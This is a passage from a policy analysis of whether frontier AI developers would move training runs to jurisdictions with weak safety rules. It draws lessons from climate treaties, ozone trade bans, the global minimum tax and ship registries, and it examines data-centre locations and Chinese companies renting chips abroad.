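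The investment results are probably a better guide to AI than the trade results, because choosing where to run the next training job resembles choosing where to open a new subsidiary. A developer that rents its chips would also leave little capital behind if it moved. None of these studies covers a rule that delays a product, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in AI.

### The United States Senate and the exemption

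Worry about the uncapped countries also helped to keep the United States, the largest industrialised emitter, out of the treaty. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It advised against signing any agreement that set new emission limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. The vote was 95 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

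The senators called the exemption "environmentally flawed" and named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the countries it covered. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the OECD countries as early as 2015. They also predicted lost jobs and trade disadvantages for the United States, which is the harm leakage would do to a country that lost factories.

The resolution was advisory, but the United States can't ratify a treaty without the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate. The protocol would have required the United States to cut its emissions 7% below 1990 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. In *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), President Bush said he opposed it partly because it "exempts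 80 percent of the world", and he cited the 95–0 vote.

It's hard to tell how much the exemption mattered by itself. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, so a treaty with caps for everyone might have failed too. Senator Byrd made both complaints in the *Statement of Senator Robert C. Byrd*, warning of a protocol that would damage American industry without addressing the environmental threat. Most of Bush's letter concerns coal, electricity prices and an energy shortage in California. The complaint about unfairness may have been partly a respectable way to refuse a costly treaty.

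The wording of the Byrd-Hagel resolution left room for a compromise. Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* describes the senators as objecting to binding commitments for developed countries without binding commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not require the commitments to be equal, so a loose limit on China's emissions growth might have met that condition. Legislators in the United States or China could raise the same objection to a tiered AI agreement, even before any developer had relocated.

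### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the US Senate approved by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, was also easier on developing countries. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of them got ten extra years but still had to comply. Industrialised countries largely stopped making and using CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Since 1991 a fund financed by the richer members has helped developing countries pay for the change.

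Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out. The original text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required every member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-members. The amended version, also published by UNEP, extends the import ban to more groups of chemicals.

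The original Article 4 also bound developing members. They could keep making controlled chemicals during the grace period before their own limits on use began in 1999, but from 1993 they could not export them to any non-member. The article allowed trade with a non-member that could show, with data, that it was following the controls, so a country could avoid the penalty without joining.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join, but money also seems to have mattered. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, then joined in 1991 and 1992. It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Because almost every country joined, members rarely had to use the trade ban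 against one determined to stay out, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

Near-universal membership did not prevent smuggling. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States, where a tax and the approaching ban had pushed up the price. Factories in Russia and in developing countries still made them, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to import. The treaty's two timetables had left CFCs cheap and legal to make in some countries while they were expensive in others. In response, the members agreed in 1997 to license trade in the chemicals, and import and export licences are now mandatory, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

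Scientists who monitor the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had started rising again after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China was a full member of the Montreal Protocol with a binding duty, and the global ban had been in place since 2010. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Binding every state hadn't prevented the violations, but scientists could detect them by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. Training an AI model in secret releases nothing that a monitoring station on another continent could measure.

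### Profits and the global minimum tax

A company can shift its profits to a low-tax country without moving a factory. It might sell a patent to a subsidiary there, and its other subsidiaries then pay that one to use the patent. The profits appear in the low-tax country, even if nobody there did the research.

*The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, estimates how much profit multinationals shift to havens by comparing companies' profits with the wages they pay. In most countries, foreign-owned companies earn well under a dollar of profit for each dollar of wages, much as local companies do. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies earned about eight dollars. The paper treats the excess profits of foreign-owned companies in havens as shifted, and concludes that in 2015 multinationals moved 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries, more than $600 billion,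 to havens.

The method could count some genuine profits as shifted, since some companies in Ireland make valuable products with few workers. Still, the estimated share of shifted profits is larger than most carbon leakage rates, as one would expect when moving profits costs little. Havens also benefit, because a low tax on large foreign profits can bring in more money than a high tax on local profits alone.

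In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for staff and buildings, the group owes another $10 million under the minimum tax. The low-tax country has the first chance to collect it. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates can.

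This makes it pointless for a haven to offer these groups a rate below 15%, because they pay the difference anyway and the haven loses the revenue to another government. This works even if the haven hasn't signed anything. The AI equivalent would be a testing duty that applied to a developer wherever it trained its model, and that the countries where it sells the model could enforce if its home country didn't.

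Several dozen countries had put the minimum tax into law by 2026, but the United States, the largest home country for multinationals, had not. It argued that its own tax on American companies' foreign profits was sufficient, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the two rules that let governments other than the low-tax country collect the difference. Low-tax countries can still collect it themselves, but this exemption weakens the pressure on them to do so. The United States is also home to most of the leading AI developers, and could ask for a similar exemption in an AI agreement.

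### Ships and their flags

A ship is subject mainly to the law of the country where its owner registers it. Some countries run *open registries*, which accept ships from foreign owners with few conditions. In 1922 an American company moved two liners to Panama's registry so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. The open registries of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now account for roughly 45% of the world's shipping capacity, far more than those countries' own trade would require.

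Countries that register foreign ships also have seats in the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that writes shipping treaties. Many of those treaties take effect only once countries with a certain share of world tonnage have ratified them, so the more foreign ships a country registers, the more influence it has over the rules for those ships. A tiered AI agreement could have a similar effect if it weighted votes by computing capacity.

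Other governments responded by using their control over ports. After the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner fixes any dangerous defects, and can ban a ship that repeatedly fails. They apply the main safety treaties even to ships from countries that haven't ratified them. The authorities also publish rankings of flags based on their ships' records, much as the Financial Action Task Force names countries with weak controls on money laundering, and inspect ships from poorly ranked flags more often.

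A registry with a bad record loses customers because its ships face delays in port. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the inspectors' list of good performers, which shows that a country can remain an open registry and still enforce safety standards. Port inspections work less well on ships that avoid ports with strict inspectors. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil do this, some under false flags.

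### Which lessons apply to AI

The chip industry, like the CFC industry, has few producers, so a version of Article 4 is at least possible for chips. Supplier states could refuse to sell to any country that hosts untested frontier training, while continuing to sell to non-members that follow the rules. They could also forbid lower-tier members from reselling chips to outsiders. CFC smuggling suggests that some chips would get through, particularly if some countries could buy them freely while others paid a high price.

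Large data centres are also hard to hide, since a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about as much electricity as a small city. But an inspector can't tell from a data centre's electricity bill whether its customer is training a new model or running an old one, let alone whether anyone has tested the model. Carbon is easier to check, because an inspector can estimate a steel plant's emissions fairly well from the amount of steel it makes.

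Remote access separates AI from steel and CFCs more sharply. Foreign steel has to pass through customs before a German company can use it, so governments can count it, tax it or turn it back. Nothing passes through customs when a developer trains a model abroad over a network. In this respect training is closer to profit shifting, which mostly moves computer records, although a training run does need physical machines in a particular place. Tax authorities dealt with profit shifting by pursuing the company, and border controls would have done little.

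The comparison with carbon leakage rates is misleading because AI models can be copied. If a single training run in a haven produced a dangerous model, anyone who obtained the weights could copy it any number of times, and testing every other model would not prevent that. An agreement could therefore fail even with a leakage rate that climate economists would consider low.

Governments could adapt port inspections to developers that want to sell in large markets by asking for the same test results before any model goes on sale, wherever the developer trained it and whether or not the host state had joined the agreement. Most leading companies need customers in the United States, Europe or China, as shipowners need access to ports there. The check would come only after training, which is too late if the danger is that someone steals the model or that it causes harm during training. It would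 also miss a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because there would be no sale to block.

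## Where AI computing capacity is located and whose law reaches it

A developer can rent chips on another continent, but those chips are in a building in one country, and some company operates them. Researchers have counted the buildings and the operators. Their counts show where a developer could go to escape AI rules and help explain why companies have built there.

### Data centres outside the United States

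*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines which governments could claim authority over data centres outside the United States. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya, for example, would come under Kenyan law because of its location and potentially under American law because its operator is American.

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries in 2024 with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand and recorded 775 projects in 123 countries. The list includes supercomputers, cloud services and data centres that are not yet built. The investments they found total $360 billion. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the team used the money invested as a stand-in for computing power.

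By that measure, American companies operate 48% of the capacity outside the United States but only 18% of the projects. Their share rises to 56% for projects that reportedly involve AI. Chinese companies operate 5%, most of it inside China, and companies from the host country operate 11%. The team found no operator for the other 36%, so the American share could be between 48% and 84%.

Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States government has a possible legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing power. This claim falls short of control because the host government may object, and Congress would first have to impose a duty on the companies. Congress did so for stored data with the CLOUD Act,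 but it hasn't done so for safety tests.

The review probably misses a good deal. The team searched using a standard question about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured state-backed schemes over ordinary commercial ones. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the growth in the Gulf and Malaysia. The review records who operates a data centre but not who rents it, so a Chinese company's use of chips in a Malaysian-run centre isn't counted as Chinese.

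The dataset holds more than 1,000 quotations from public sources, many of them about why governments and companies wanted these projects. Richardson and colleagues published the quotations without analysing them, so the review has no findings about motives. About 12% of projects reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country or a shortage of money, energy, staff or chips. In the Netherlands, environmental rules repeatedly held up planning. Russia had the highest rate of such setbacks at 36%, followed by Pakistan and Malaysia at 30% each, though Malaysia's boom continued.

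### Shares of world capacity

The American share is larger for AI computing alone. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing in the United States in 2025, 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. That leaves a little over 6% for everywhere else, including the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Synergy's 54% is lower, probably because it covers all the large cloud companies' data centres, including those that store files and run websites.

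Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It adds up the chips each company has acquired and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. The conversion uses each chip's highest rated speed, which is only a rough guide to actual performance, and the data omit some owners.

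All five companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI chips through their owners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a compatible estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. If either country declined to regulate its companies abroad, other governments would have little ability to reach those companies' chips through their owners.

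Even the remaining 6% could matter, because a haven needs only one cluster large enough for a training run.

### The Gulf

Far more data-centre capacity has been announced in the Gulf than is being built. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt running, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by the news service EnterpriseAM in October 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. The figures cover all data centres, not only those used for AI.

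The largest plan is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. It would have five times the capacity of everything now running in the region. At full load it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5% of the electricity all the Gulf states generated in 2023. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project that OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are building with the Emirati company G42. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

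The United States has approved far fewer chips than a campus of that size would hold. In 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has about 100,000 chips of the previous model and a capacity of just over 200 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. G42 has since gained licence-free access until April 2027, while Humain still depends on a licence that the US government can revoke.

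Even the 2025 allowance would let either company host a frontier training run if it put all its approved chips into one cluster. A GB300 performs two to two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so 35,000 of them could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in five or six weeks.

Outside leverage over such a run would lie mainly with the United States. EnterpriseAM notes that the chips are American and so is much of the software on them, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. If Washington wanted to stop a run in a Gulf state, it could put pressure on the chip supplier, the cloud company and often the developer. Few other governments could do much about a run that Washington didn't object to.

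Building data centres in the Gulf has become more dangerous. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Bahrain centre had helped supply intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. A developer can copy a partly trained model to another country during training, but it would still lose chips and time if the data centre were hit.

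Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. EnterpriseAM reports that security consultants put the cost of fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million a site. The security costs are small for a data centre worth billions, and construction has continued.

### Malaysia and its neighbours

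In November 2026, 55 of the 117 data centres that Malaysia's government had approved were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The gap is much wider in electricity terms, since current capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts and the trade minister puts the maximum demand of all 117 centres at about 23.5 gigawatts. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, count 12.3 gigawatts of projects that have secured a power supply.

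Companies may never build much of the computing capacity planned in Southeast Asia. A former manager of a Malaysian project said in The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price. He thought new American chip rules could stop up to half of the capacity contracted in the region.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Outsiders can't easily check this because Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users.

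Other estimates are hard to reconcile with that one. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Johor has roughly 60% of the country's data centres, so if it also has 60% of the capacity, ByteDance alone would lease 54% of the national total. But a source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and used the space for ordinary processors. The estimate of one half may therefore be about right for data centres in general but badly wrong for AI chips.

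Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips in Malaysia are getting around rules that deny them those chips. Their presence there, like chip smuggling, is therefore weak evidence that developers would go to Malaysia to avoid a safety test.

Malaysian law places few requirements on data centre operators. They can import AI chips without a licence, but since July 2025 they have needed a permit to send American ones out of the country. Nvidia's contracts also require its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. The government is drafting a law that would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and number of imported AI chips. Officials would then know where the large clusters are, but not what anyone trains on them.

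Malaysia's government has also begun to enforce foreign rules. In November 2026 it told operators not to serve seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted. The trade minister said that anyone unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. A state with few AI rules of its own can evidently apply another country's rules when its chip supply depends on doing so.

Singapore did much to create the data-centre boom in Johor. It stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and electricity, and has rationed approvals since. Developers went across the strait to Malaysia, and some to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Thailand has offered tax breaks to attract data-centre investors. Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have so far mattered less than Malaysia as hosts for AI training, but American officials included all three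 in the November 2026 rule on chip shipments.

### AI law in the host countries

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed the laws and guidance of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 382 provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% were in binding law, and most of those bind someone other than the company that built the model.

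The study covers the EU, South Korea, the UAE and Singapore among the hosts in this table. The other rows describe national and state laws directly.

| Host | Binding AI duties on a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty to test; California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| China | Security assessment and registration for AI services open to the public |
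| European Union | Testing, risk assessment and incident reporting for models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | Risk management for models that pass 10²⁶ FLOP and meet two further conditions |
| United Arab Emirates | None at federal level; data-protection conditions in one Dubai free zone |
| Singapore | None; voluntary testing tools and guidance |
| Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia | None at the end of 2025; voluntary guidelines or draft laws |

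Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges a developer to evaluate its model, but their detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such an obligation.

Schwab and colleagues found 32 AI provisions in the UAE, more than in most of the sample, but only two are binding. Both are in the data-protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre and set conditions on commercial uses of AI. The country's ethics guidelines warn against systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, which is closer to the fears about frontier AI than most national rules are. The provisions include no requirement or recommendation that developers report serious incidents.

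The study may understate what the Emirati government can do, because it leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, and relies on AI-assisted translation of Arabic texts. An expert consulted for the study said that banks treat the central bank's non-binding guidance as law because they could lose their licence if they ignored it. A government that can direct its state-owned utilities to connect a data centre quickly could presumably direct them to disconnect one. It is less clear that it would do so for safety reasons, particularly if its own investment fund had a stake in the developer.

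Moving a training run to one of these countries would change a developer's legal duties less than the table suggests. An American developer that moved a run from Texas to Abu Dhabi would not avoid a federal testing duty, because the US has none. It would still have to report to California, whose law applies to the developer rather than the data centre. EU duties would apply once it put the model on the European market, wherever the model was trained.

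American and European regulators would, however, need the host state's consent to inspect the machines. This requirement matters most for rules about training itself, such as a pause or a limit on the size of training runs, because a company can satisfy a testing rule with evidence gathered anywhere.

### Why companies build where they do

AI computing capacity has so far been built where power, capital and chips are available and data centres can open quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled what a 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth over twelve years in ten countries, and found that the time it takes to start operating affects its value most. A one-year delay costs an American centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks $338 million.

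They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Before the war, the UAE ranked first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. It falls 1.7% behind in their short-war scenario, which assumes a six-month delay and higher costs, and drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind, in the long-war scenario. The figures are rough and rely mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training.

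Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news for the reasons six American companies chose their data center sites. The main reasons they found were renewable energy, good electricity and fibre networks, cool climates, tax incentives and stable policy. Companies like to mention renewable energy in their reports, so the financial model is probably a better guide to how they choose sites. Neither study lists weak AI safety rules as an attraction, but the financial model has no term for them, so it couldn't have found such an effect.

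Companies do engage in regulatory arbitrage when they choose where to build data centres, but mostly over rules on planning and power, not AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe American developers choosing states with few obstacles, such as Georgia and Oklahoma, where some legislators now want to block new centres. Kenanga's analysts expect cloud companies that face building restrictions in the United States to move some projects to Malaysia. Copyright may be an exception, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it could make frontier AI training difficult in some countries.

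Having few AI rules has not been enough to attract computing capacity. Australia puts no binding duties on model developers, yet in June 2026 it had no major AI cluster publicly known to be running. The EU's combination of strict rules and little capacity doesn't support the haven theory, because the United States already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began that August.

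This is weak evidence of what would happen under a demanding agreement, because developers have had so little to escape so far. On a data centre worth $10 billion, the UAE's 3.5% advantage comes to about $350 million, while the 60-day testing delay in the earlier example cost the developer $1.25 billion. A rule that burdensome could easily outweigh the differences in tax and electricity prices that guide companies now. Developers who moved would still need chips, however, and lenders in Malaysia put about half of their data-centre deals on hold in November 2026 when the supply came into doubt. As one banker there said, "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute".

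Counts of data centres by location also can't show whether a cluster is training a model or running one, or what would have happened under different rules. Most don't separate AI chips from other computers. Data centres take two years or more to build, so those running in late 2026 mostly reflect decisions from 2024 or earlier. A developer that rented existing chips could respond to a new rule within weeks without changing the number of data centres in any country.

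## Developers that train models abroad

Chinese companies have trained AI models in other countries since at least 2024, mostly because the United States won't let them buy its best chips. Companies that face safety laws have threatened to leave and held back products, but none appears to have moved a frontier training run abroad to avoid a safety duty.

### Hard drives in suitcases

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers used the servers to train the model and later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in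 a Wall Street Journal article, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, which does not name the company.

They carried the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. Before the trip, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data was abroad.

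The company also took care over who appeared as the customer. It had started using the data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also used four suitcases for the drives to avoid making customs officers suspicious, whereas a year earlier they had put all the drives in one.

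These servers usually hold eight chips each, so the company probably had about 2,400. If they were H100s, they would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than three years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. The case is good evidence that a developer can move a training run across a border with little more than a rental contract and some shell companies, but the run was much smaller than those for frontier models. The account also relies largely on what people involved said. A week after the article appeared, Malaysia's government was still checking it, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

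### Why renting was mostly legal

American export controls covered the shipment of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the rules did not cover the service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that advice "widely cited". As late as May 2026, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) described renting computing capacity in this way as perfectly legal, even from data centres inside the United States.

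BIS has changed its position on chip rentals. A licence rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals by Chinese companies, and BIS maintains that many of these were already illegal. It argues that a 2023 rule against exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China also covered chips that the entity would only rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks this claim. In August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* had questioned whether BIS could police cloud contracts at all, because the bureau had built its powers around the movement of physical goods.

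Most Chinese companies could reasonably think in 2025 that they were within the law, whatever the courts eventually decide. The one in Malaysia was apparently less sure, since it used three local directors.

### The larger companies

By late 2025 much bigger companies were training abroad. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that both companies ran parts of the large training runs for their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The shift had accelerated since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese companies leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators. A data-centre executive based in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for them.

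Accounts differ on the chips. Jacobs describes chips from the H100 and A100 families, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says the servers ran on H20s. The difference matters because a developer that went abroad only for H20s was replacing what it had just lost, while one that went for H100s was getting better chips than it could legally have bought at home.

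Tan gives two cases with numbers:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data centre, to train systems for finance and science.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model.

A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. If Tencent's chips form a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven weeks. INF Tech's chips would take about seven weeks for 10²⁵ operations and sixteen months for 10²⁶.

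ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November rule, reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier that month, after American officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

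DeepSeek was the notable exception in 2025. People who know its operations told the Financial Times that it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans and could still do full-scale training in China. This may have changed. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted an analysis in November 2026 claiming that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The analysis can't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

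### How much computing power China rents

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so every total is an estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range, from about 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of the deals that journalists have uncovered, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if the reports are accurate. For the upper figure, King starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts the chips that went to China, the chips of companies that don't rent them out, and the capacity that American frontier developers use. This figure is a ceiling because Chinese companies would have had to rent all the remaining chips to reach it.

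ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) works the other way, building its estimate from individual clusters. It assigns each known project a range of possible sizes and adds a multiplier for undiscovered capacity. A simulation then draws values from these ranges many times and adds them up. The median for rented compute was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest unknown was the cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies would need and arrived at nearly the same national total, 2.8 million. The second method involved a good deal of guessing, so the match offers only some support for the national total, and it does not confirm the rented share.

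The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects faster growth, with rented capacity making up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, gives the figures behind these shares. Rented capacity rises from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the national total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The total counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

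| Estimate | Rented capacity, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | About 37% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million in clusters large enough for frontier training | About a fifth overall; a third of frontier-capable computing |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | About a quarter |
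| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | About a third |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of Chinese compute rented abroad fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November because it adopted a new model of China's total compute, not because companies rented less. Its count from Epoch AI's data on individual sites suggests that they rented more. Sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three data centres in Johor, two of them DayOne's, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at such sites.

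The estimates rely on many of the same press reports and much of the same Epoch AI data, so their agreement on roughly a million is weaker evidence than it seems. They also cover every use of the chips, not only training.

The projection for 2027 dates from before BIS began to enforce the new rule and is probably too high if BIS enforces the rule strictly. ChinaTalk doubts that BIS will.

### Whether rented chips can train frontier models

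Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk's April article said it probably would, but a reader objected in the comments that the distance between China and the data centre shouldn't matter for training. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data constantly, so they need to be near one another, but the engineers can be anywhere. The company in Malaysia managed with data that arrived by plane. Latency would be a serious problem only if a developer tried to join a Malaysian cluster to one in China, or to combine small rentals in several countries.

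The same reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. If so, Chinese law is part of the reason Chinese developers train their models at home.

The small size of these rentals is a better objection. Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is fair for INF Tech and most of the smaller rentals, but not for Tencent's Japanese deal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes practical difficulties that apply at any size. Tenants may have to share the hardware, and they depend on someone else's construction schedule.

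By November ChinaTalk had reversed its view, arguing that rented chips suit frontier training better than most domestic ones because they sit in much larger clusters. Its 1.2 million figure counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, a low threshold for frontier training, so the capacity that could support a leading model is presumably smaller.

Company statements after the November rule are more persuasive than either article. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Executives don't usually volunteer bad news to investors, and Tencent would have had no reason to expect slower training if it used foreign chips only to run finished models. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that a person familiar with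 Moonshot said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Lin also mentions a delay to the Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November. The rule can't explain much of the delay, because it had been in force for a week when Reuters reported the news, and some existing providers had until February 2027 to get permission. American companies had also been blocking Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, which may have hurt Zhipu sooner.

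### Developers that face safety laws

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Apparently no documented case exists of a developer moving a frontier training run to escape any of these or the Illinois law. In the best-known disputes over regulation, companies have made threats, delayed products and refused to sign agreements.

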